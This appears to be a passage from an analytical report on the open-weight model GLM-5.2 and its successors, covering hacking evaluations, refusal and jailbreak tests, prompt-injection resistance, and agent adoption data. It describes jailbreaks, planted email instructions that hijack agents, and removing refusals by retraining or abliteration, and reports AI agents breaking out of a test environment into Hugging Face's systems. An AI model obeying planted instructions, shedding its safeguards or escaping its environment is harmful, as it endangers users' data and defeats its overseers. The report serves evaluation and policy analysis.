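Opus 4.8 came third and GLM-5.2 last on all three. Four models are too few to prove a general rule, but these results are no evidence that a developer can make a model much better at programming without also making it better at hacking.

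### How good was it at hacking?

ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable version and the patch, and tries to write a program that exploits the flaw as fully as possible. The score is the share of 16 milestones, from causing a crash to taking full control, that the model reaches across all the flaws. CTF-Archive uses 285 difficult puzzles like those in security competitions. CAISI combined these results with those from older tests and placed GLM-5.2 near Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February.

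AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks. The easiest 18 suit a technical person with little security experience, and the hardest eight usually need a specialist with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at every level of difficulty.

The second was a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The attack has 32 steps, and GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average over ten runs. The best American models reached 28.5 in later tests by UK AISI and CAISI. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-protected company would be harder to attack.

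GLM-5.2 was also cheaper for this work. On short tasks that both models solved every time, AISI put the cost per task at $6.12 for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for Opus 4.6. Low prices help an attacker a lot if they can check automatically whether an attack worked, since failed attempts cost little.

Some early reports made the model sound more dangerous than this. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep had found it on a par with leading American models. According to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*, the model solved 28 of Graphistry's 59 challenges and tied some closed models, but Claude Opus solved 35 in Graphistry's own harness. The tests mostly involved investigating incidents and finding flaws, which falls short of carrying out a complete attack.

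### What it would and wouldn't refuse

CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. With the most effective one, GLM-5.2 still refused most requests, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed.

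But GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks. The tasks were much closer to a real attack than answering a question is, but the instructions didn't mention a victim. The model's refusals seem to depend on how a request sounds, and a sensible attacker wouldn't state a harmful purpose. Security researchers also build exploits to show that a flaw is serious, so a model that refused all such work couldn't help them do this.

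GLM-5.2 refused even less often in tests by the non-profit SaferAI. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that it refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology (biology that could serve medicine or weapons). SaferAI put the model's abilities in both fields a few months behind those of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The hacking comparison with Opus 4.7 is incomplete because that model refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the tests. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos concluded that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk." A criminal can get more use from a model that always helps, even if it is slightly weaker than one that refuses.

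SaferAI's result doesn't necessarily contradict CAISI's. If SaferAI presented its hacking problems as tasks to complete, without stating a bad motive, they resembled the ten that GLM-5.2 accepted in CAISI's test.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than American ones. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so the result is good evidence that the model is willing to discuss dangerous biology but little evidence of whether it could help anyone do harm.

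CAISI tested the American models with their makers' filters on and GLM-5.2 with no added filters, because that is how each reaches its users. A company that hosts GLM-5.2 could add its own filters, and its customers would then see more refusals, but they could move to a host without filters.

### Can outsiders hijack it?

An agent can do harm even when its user has good intentions. If someone asks an agent to summarise their email, for example, one message might contain a hidden instruction to forward the company's contracts to a stranger. If the agent obeys, the sender has hijacked it. This risk matters especially for GLM-5.2 because people who run it privately often do so to protect confidential files.

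CAISI built a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents, and planted instructions for four malicious tasks in each of the three places. For each model and each pairing of task and place, it chose the best of 31 public attacks and tried it on new scenarios. None of the chosen attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI also used a program to generate new attacks tailored to each model's weaknesses. GLM-5.2 resisted these for more rounds than the other open models but fewer than the American ones. This ranking is provisional because the second test used only one malicious task and one place.

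Openness probably makes hijacking easier over time, because an attacker can download the model, try millions of messages in private, and send only the one that works. To practise on a closed model, the attacker has to use its maker's servers, where the maker may notice.

### Why the safeguards come off

A closed model is trained to refuse harmful requests, and its provider also filters inputs and outputs, looks for abuse and closes accounts. A downloaded model has only the protection trained into its weights, and its owner can change those weights. Further training on examples of obedient answers can undo the refusals. Another method, abliteration, finds the internal activity that accompanies refusal and edits the weights to suppress it. Because training adds refusal on top of a model's abilities, a person can remove it and keep most of those abilities.

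Altering an open model costs little compared with building one. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost at about $1,200 for GLM-5.3. CAISI didn't test altered copies of GLM-5.2, and describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

Lambert replied that unauthorised people regularly get hold of closed models such as Mythos Preview, and that others jailbreak them. This weakens the contrast between open and closed models, but a closed model's developer can do more to stop misuse after it starts. Anthropic responded to the hole in Fable 5's safeguards by adding a new filter for every user, which Z.ai can't do for copies of GLM-5.2 that other people already have. A company can also close an account that someone is using with a stolen password, though a thief who stole the model's weights would keep access, as someone who downloaded GLM-5.2 does.

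Filters are also more effective against long attacks than short questions. Suppose a filter has a 2 per cent chance of catching each message in a 300-message attack. The chance that it misses all of them is 0.98 to the power 300, or about 0.2 per cent. Real filters do worse, because a disguise that gets past a filter once will often do so again, and an attacker can open another account. Still, agents' jobs are long enough to give the maker of a closed model many chances to notice an attack, which nobody has when the attacker runs a private copy of an open model.

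Removing the safeguards doesn't make the model more capable. Its risk should be judged by what it adds to what attackers could already do, which *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls marginal risk. In June, someone who could reliably jailbreak Opus 4.8 would have gained little from GLM-5.2, but someone who couldn't, or who feared that Anthropic would report them, gained roughly the abilities of a model from February without anyone monitoring how they used it.

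### Help for defenders

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. The guardrails on American models kept Hugging Face from using them to investigate, so it used GLM-5.2, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. An investigator has to show the model the intruder's commands, and a filter may mistake this for planning an attack.

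Z.ai says its models have found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux operating system, and rates over 1,000 of them as critical or high in severity, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The company also offers to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. But somebody still has to repair each flaw, and an attacker with the same model can look for the ones not yet repaired.

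AISI adds that some safety research, including part of its own, requires access to the weights. It sees the lag between closed and open models, four to seven months by its figures, as time for defenders to prepare. They can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

AISI warned that GLM-5.2's results didn't show whether open models would soon match the large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. By one measure, the next GLM matched them in August.

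On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back its weights for two weeks because of its hacking ability. Selected security partners tested it first. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, which works on AI governance, said that as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had ever publicly given safety as the reason for delaying open weights. Z.ai argued that the world needed an "open shield" as well as open attack surfaces, and acknowledged that it could not control the model after release.

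The newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further, without changing its design. Z.ai deliberately rewarded the model for finding flaws, but the model's ability to exploit them also rose more than Z.ai intended, and its ExploitBench score went from 24.4 to 54.4. Anyone with GLM-5.2's weights could attempt similar training, though few could build enough practice tasks or pay for the computing.

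Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded on 17 August that open models with hacking skills near the best would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm may have been excessive, citing Kimi K3, which the British and American institutes had tested in July. Kimi K3 didn't gain full control on any of the 41 ExploitBench flaws, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20.

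Later evidence favours Brockman. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 29 September 2026) reported Anthropic's own tests. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be chance. On another test, GLM-5.3 took full control of programs in 4 of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview in 6. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both scored zero on that test, which suggests that GLM-5.2 was below the level that had made Anthropic withhold Mythos Preview.

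Simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude. Anthropic sells Claude, a closed rival, and benefits if people distrust open models. But Z.ai's score of 54.4 is close to the 57.2 that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. The delay gave Z.ai's partners a two-week head start but doesn't seem to have produced lasting safeguards.

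### Should governments restrict open weights?

The main argument for restricting open models is that a mistaken release can't be undone. A government can order a company to withdraw a closed model, as the US did with Fable 5, but no order can recall every copy of GLM-5.2. The number of developers adds to the problem. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, counts at least seven Chinese companies with strong open-weight models and calls Chinese AI a serious and growing threat to American security. There were also early signs of misuse. According to Axios, researchers at the security company Dream found in August that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

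Lambert admits that a Mythos-class model open to everyone is frightening. He fears a ban on open models more, because closed models would keep improving and one or two companies would control them. A ban would also take open models away from Hugging Face's investigators, while criminals who had kept copies could still use them.

How many attackers an American ban would stop depends on where they run the model. Most can't afford suitable machines, so a ban on hosting would remove their easiest way to use it. But at the prices Pegatron's researchers used, four chips, enough to hold GLM-5.2, rent for about $16 an hour, and the company renting them out doesn't need to know what runs on them. A ban would therefore inconvenience law-abiding users most, and casual attackers more than serious ones.

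By 6 October, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert thought this weakened the case for a ban, according to Blog Donweb's *GLM-5.3* (2026). The lack of attributed attacks is weak evidence, because a model's maker has no record of its use on private machines, and victims rarely learn which model an attacker used. On 30 October, after a wave of critical flaws that people called "Black October", Lambert wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that the cyber risks of AI had started to materialise, but that the effort to repair the internet's software had probably sped up too.

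The most useful time to act is before release, when a developer can still test the model, strengthen it, warn defenders or keep it closed. California and the European Union already require developers to disclose how they manage risks, but governments have mostly not prescribed particular safeguards. In August, the Trump administration appeared to be considering rules for open models.

American rules can't stop a company in Beijing from publishing its weights, so China's policy matters more for models like GLM-5.2. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that researchers saw the Chinese government weighing the security risks against its innovation strategy, and that a change in regulation might be close.

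## Did the shift to open agents follow?

Agents did move to open models in 2026, at least on the two platforms that publish detailed figures. But most of them used much cheaper models than GLM-5.2, and developers of closed models still received most of the money. GLM-5.2 was the strongest open model for only about a month.

### How GLM-5.2 started

One platform is OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models through a single account. The other is AI Gateway, run by Vercel, the web-hosting company whose chief executive had praised GLM-5.2's coding. Both forward customers' requests to the models and count the tokens.

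OpenRouter's customers used 2.11 trillion tokens with GLM-5.2 in the week of 22 to 28 June, 66 per cent more than the week before, according to *Chinese AI models lead in usage for the ninth week running* (Song, 2026). The model ranked seventh, with 4.5 per cent of all tokens.

GLM-5.2's growth on Vercel looks more dramatic, but it started from a launch when hardly anyone was using the model. Harpreet Arora, who runs Vercel's infrastructure for agents, said that no other model had spread as fast in 2026, Quartz (2026) reports. In its first full week, daily tokens grew about 27-fold and the number of customers about 80-fold. The average customer therefore used only about a third as much as at the start, and many were probably just trying it out. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) ranks GLM-5.2 11th by tokens in the last week of June, which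 is more informative than the growth multiples.

Claude Fable 5 was unavailable throughout those two weeks, so some customers may have wanted a substitute. If that had been the main reason, spending on GLM-5.2 should have fallen when Fable 5 came back on 1 July. Instead, July was the first month in which open models earned a noticeable share of the money on Vercel:

| Month in 2026 | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
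|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Under 4% |
| June | 29% | Under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

The August figures come from *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026). In October, heise online (2026) reported that the share of tokens had passed 70 per cent.

According to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), the whole increase in spending in July came from the newest models from Z.ai and Moonshot. Moonshot's share quadrupled to 2.3 per cent, a gain of about 1.7 points, which leaves roughly 3 points for Z.ai. GLM-5.2 therefore probably contributed more than Kimi K3, which was on sale for only half the month. Customers paid more than eleven times as much per token for these two models as for DeepSeek's, so they weren't choosing them just because they were cheap. Vercel concluded that the two were the first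 open models to do a meaningful share of the work previously done by closed models.

This is the best evidence for Lambert's claim that GLM-5.2 was a credible alternative to closed agents. It may understate the model's use, because Vercel's shares count a model only when customers reached it through its maker, which excludes use of GLM-5.2 on hosts such as Fireworks. But GLM-5.2 took little from Anthropic, the company Lambert had in mind. Google accounted for most of the share that the large American developers lost in July. Anthropic's share of spending rose from 61 to 65 per cent, and it received more than 80 per cent of the money spent on coding agents.

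### Which open models did the agents use?

GLM-5.2 played a small part in a large shift. On OpenRouter, open models processed 31 per cent of tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 78 per cent in the week of 23 November 2026, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). Agents' share of tokens rose from 19 per cent to 79 per cent over about the same period. OpenRouter identifies agents by how an account behaves, such as how often it uses tools and how quickly one request follows another.

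A shift to open agents did take place on OpenRouter. If 78 per cent of tokens went to open models and 79 per cent came from agents, then at least 57 per cent (78 + 79 − 100) came from agents using open models. A year earlier, the figure was at most 19 per cent.

Open models gained share because their use grew faster, not because people gave up closed models. Total use grew from 5.4 trillion tokens a week to 250 trillion. Use of closed models grew 15-fold, from about 3.7 trillion to 55 trillion, while use of open models grew more than 100-fold.

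Lambert forecast an explosion in usage once an open model reached the level of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. Usage did explode, but it was already doing so before GLM-5.2. OpenRouter's total grew about 8 per cent a week from the start of December 2025 to late June 2026, when Song counted 46.7 trillion tokens, and at about the same rate from then until late November. GLM-5.2 didn't visibly speed up growth, though growth might have slowed without new open models.

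The move towards open models had also begun before GLM-5.2. Chinese models, most of them open, overtook American ones on OpenRouter at about the start of May. On 2 June, the investor Tomasz Tunguz found that open models accounted for 69 per cent of the tokens used by the models named in OpenRouter's ranking, a narrower measure than OpenRouter's own. On Vercel, DeepSeek's share of tokens rose from less than 1 per cent in April to 22.6 per cent in June, and most of that rise came before GLM-5.2 could have had much effect.

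DeepSeek's cheap models still dominated at the end of the year. These are selected models from OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for one week in early December:

| Rank | Model | Tokens in the week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 77.8 trillion |
| 2 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 13.0 trillion |
| 3 | GLM-5.3 Flash | 12.6 trillion |
| 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.8 trillion |
| 7 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 5.0 trillion |
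| 10 | GLM-5.3 | 3.7 trillion |

GLM-5.2 was 11th in early September, according to DoNews' weekly token ranking (2026), and by December it wasn't in the top ten. That is normal for a model nearly six months old. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports that AI models had a half-life of six weeks in Vercel's data. If that means a model loses half its use every six weeks, one released in mid-June would have kept about a sixteenth of its use by early December.

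The success of the Flash models fits the condition Lambert set in May, when he tied the explosion to a very low price. It also fits the doubts of Mowshowitz, who expected cheaper open models to get most of the work. Token counts can't show whether the Flash models were as good at agent work as GLM-5.2, though some may have been, since they came out months later.

Few companies have said publicly that they moved their work to GLM-5.2. The startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive said this saved millions, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*. Lambda, which rents out AI chips, cites an engineer at the data company Databricks who said that more corporations were asking Databricks to host GLM-5.2 for them. Lambda also wrote that AI labs were using the model as a subagent but found that it couldn't replace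 the main agent. Lambda profits when people run open models, so this admission is more convincing than its praise.

### What the figures miss

Data from OpenRouter and Vercel cover only a small and unusual part of the market. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) points out that OpenRouter's counts leave out developers' own services, the big cloud platforms, consumer apps and private machines. The counts therefore miss the use of GLM-5.2 at a company like Pegatron and on Z.ai's coding plan, and most use of Claude Code and ChatGPT. Developers choose a service like OpenRouter partly because it lets them switch models easily, so its customers probably switch models more often than most developers.

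Free trials distort the rankings too. An anonymous model called Ox Alpha reached first place on OpenRouter in the summer while it was free. Z.ai then revealed that it was GLM-5.3-Flash and ended the trial, and the paid version was third in the week to 6 September. Ranking models by spending excludes free tokens but gives more weight to expensive models.

Tokens are also a poor measure of work. In October, the average agent request on OpenRouter contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a human request. Each extra step adds another long request, so a model that needs more steps for the same task can look more popular than an efficient one.

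Downloads don't reliably measure the shift either. Hugging Face counted 410,074 downloads of GLM-5.3 in a month, but one copy can serve a whole company, and a company may download the same files many times. There is no good measure of how many jobs moved from closed agents to open ones. The figures do support the narrower conclusion that developers who can switch easily moved most of their tokens to open models but spent most of their money on closed ones.

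### Did closed models get cheaper?

Lambert expected GLM-5.2 to put pressure on prices at companies that use a lot of AI. The average price per token on Vercel did fall, by 13.6 per cent in July. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports a further fall of 23.2 per cent in August, which brings the total to about a third in two months.

The average price per token fell in July because customers moved to cheaper models, often from the same company, not because developers cut their prices. Vercel calculated that the average would have stayed flat if customers had kept using the same mix of models. The average price of an OpenAI token fell by 42 per cent in one month because 85 per cent of the tokens OpenAI added went to GPT-5-Nano, its cheapest GPT-5 model.

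OpenAI also released new cheap models. One of them, GPT-5.6 Luna, matched GLM-5.2 on Artificial Analysis's index in July at less than half the cost per task, and by early September it was the second most used model on OpenRouter. Competition from open models may have encouraged OpenAI to release Luna, but AI developers have released smaller, cheaper versions of their models for years, and better hardware and training also lower costs.

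In June, Anthropic's tokens cost 3.4 times as much on average as everyone else's on Vercel. In July they cost 4.4 times as much, partly because Fable 5 was back. Anthropic's cheapest model at the time, Haiku 4.5, cost about two-thirds of the gateway's average, while DeepSeek V4 Flash cost a sixteenth of that average, so a customer who wanted to save a lot of money had to switch to another provider.

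Even so, Anthropic's sales grew quickly. Total spending on Vercel rose by 37 per cent in July and Anthropic's share of it rose from 61 to 65.1 per cent, so spending on its models grew by about 46 per cent in a month. Vercel's figures use list prices, so customers with discounts paid less. On OpenRouter, total spending grew 8.4-fold between early January and late November, and closed models still took nearly three-quarters of it at the end, so spending on them must have grown at least sixfold. Lambert was right that demand would outweigh the competition, at least on these two platforms.

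The pressure seemed to increase in the autumn. From early October, spending on OpenRouter no longer kept up with the growth in tokens, and OpenRouter suggested that customers had begun to manage their costs more urgently. By then, the pressure came from a group of open models, and GLM-5.2 was one of the older ones.

Lambert also expected companies that host open models to gain business. Many companies saw an opportunity, since the number of hosts on OpenRouter rose from 78 to 131 during the year. That increase doesn't show how much each host earned, and some may have earned less because of the added competition.

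### The models that overtook it

The prediction that more open models of this kind would soon follow was Lambert's clearest success. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, exactly 30 days after Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights. DeepSeek updated V4 Pro on 13 August, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 the next day. By then Alibaba had Qwen3.8-Max. Z.ai's August table has scores for all of them on eight tests, and all four beat GLM-5.2 on every one. These are the scores of three of them, with GLM-5.2 and Fable 5:

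| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro (August) | GLM-5.3 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 81.0 | 88.3 | 87.9 | 88.2 | 88.0 |
| DeepSWE | 46.2 | 67.5 | 62.7 | 66.9 | 69.7 |
| CyberGym (finding security flaws) | 77.2 | 80.0 | 83.3 | 84.5 | 83.8 |
| Toolathlon Verified (using many tools) | 59.9 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 |
| AutomationBench | 26.2 | 46.7 | 43.2 | 48.2 | 46.2 |
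| Agents' Last Exam | 23.8 | 27.6 | 25.7 | 28.5 | 23.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 54.7 | 59.8 | 60.0 | 62.5 | 63.9 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (office work) | 1,508 | 1,682 | 1,590 | 1,769 | 1,743 |

GLM-5.3 is the most interesting comparison, because further training of GLM-5.2 raised the score on Terminal-Bench 3.0 from 4.6 to 28.3. The earlier formula for long tasks implies that errors per step fell by 48 per cent on both DeepSWE (log 0.669 / log 0.462 = 0.52) and SWE-Marathon, where the score rose from 19.4 to 42.5. The previous upgrade, from GLM-5.1 to GLM-5.2, had reduced errors by about 55 per cent on those tests. So Z.ai nearly repeated the improvement that had impressed Lambert, in about two months and without a new base model.

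On 23 November, Z.ai gave its coding subscribers GLM-5.4, which accepts images. The lack of image input had bothered even GLM-5.2's admirers. Z.ai had not yet published the new model's benchmark results or parameter count, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). It said it would open the model to other software after a safety evaluation and planned to release the weights responsibly, according to Yicai's *GLM-5.4 opens to all GLM Coding Plan users* (2026). GLM-5.4 was new in OpenRouter's ranking in early December, so Z.ai had evidently opened it to other software, but it remains a closed model until the weights are released.

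Some of the newer open models come from outside China. Amazon's Ergo, also new on OpenRouter in early December, ranked first among the site's new and trending models with 2.51 trillion tokens in a week, compared with 1.4 trillion for GLM-5.4. Many people try a model when it first appears, so these figures are weak evidence of how good either one is.

### Did an open model reach Fable 5?

Lambert, on Interconnects, quoted Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, as forecasting that open models would reach Fable's level before the first quarter of 2027. Mowshowitz, who would have bet against the forecast, understood Tang to mean that Z.ai itself would have a Mythos-level model by the end of 2026.

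Tang's forecast already looked accurate in August on the eight tests above. GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 on five of them and was less than 3 points behind on the other three. On 1 September, the best open model was also only two points below Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's index, at 30 per cent of the price, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

Both comparisons probably flatter the open models. They measure Fable 5 with a "fallback", which apparently means that another model answers when Fable 5's safeguards block a request, so Fable 5's own ability may be higher. Z.ai also chose the tests in its table and ran many of them itself. And even in that table, GLM-5.3 was well behind the best closed model on several harder tests:

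| Test | GLM-5.3 | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 28.3 | 34.6 |
| NL2Repo (writing a whole project from a description) | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| ProgramBench | 19.0 | 33.0 |
| ExploitBench | 54.4 | 78.0 |
| ExploitGym, with six hours per task (tasks solved out of 869) | 130 | 293 |

Open models had therefore caught up on Terminal-Bench 2.1, office work and business automation, but not on writing whole programs or on the hardest hacking tasks. The Mythos version of Tang's forecast came closest to being right, because GLM-5.3's ExploitBench result is near the one CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, the first Mythos-class model.

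Mowshowitz was still narrowly winning his bet in early December, though he didn't say how he would decide whether a model was as strong as Fable 5. GLM-5.3 was already about level on the average of common tests, but not by his own rule, which treats an open model's benchmark scores as the upper limit of how good it could be. Independent tests of GLM-5.4 could change the result, and Z.ai said in November that a significantly larger model would follow soon.

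Closed developers also kept releasing models. By November, Databricks was tracking business use of Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, all newer than Fable 5.
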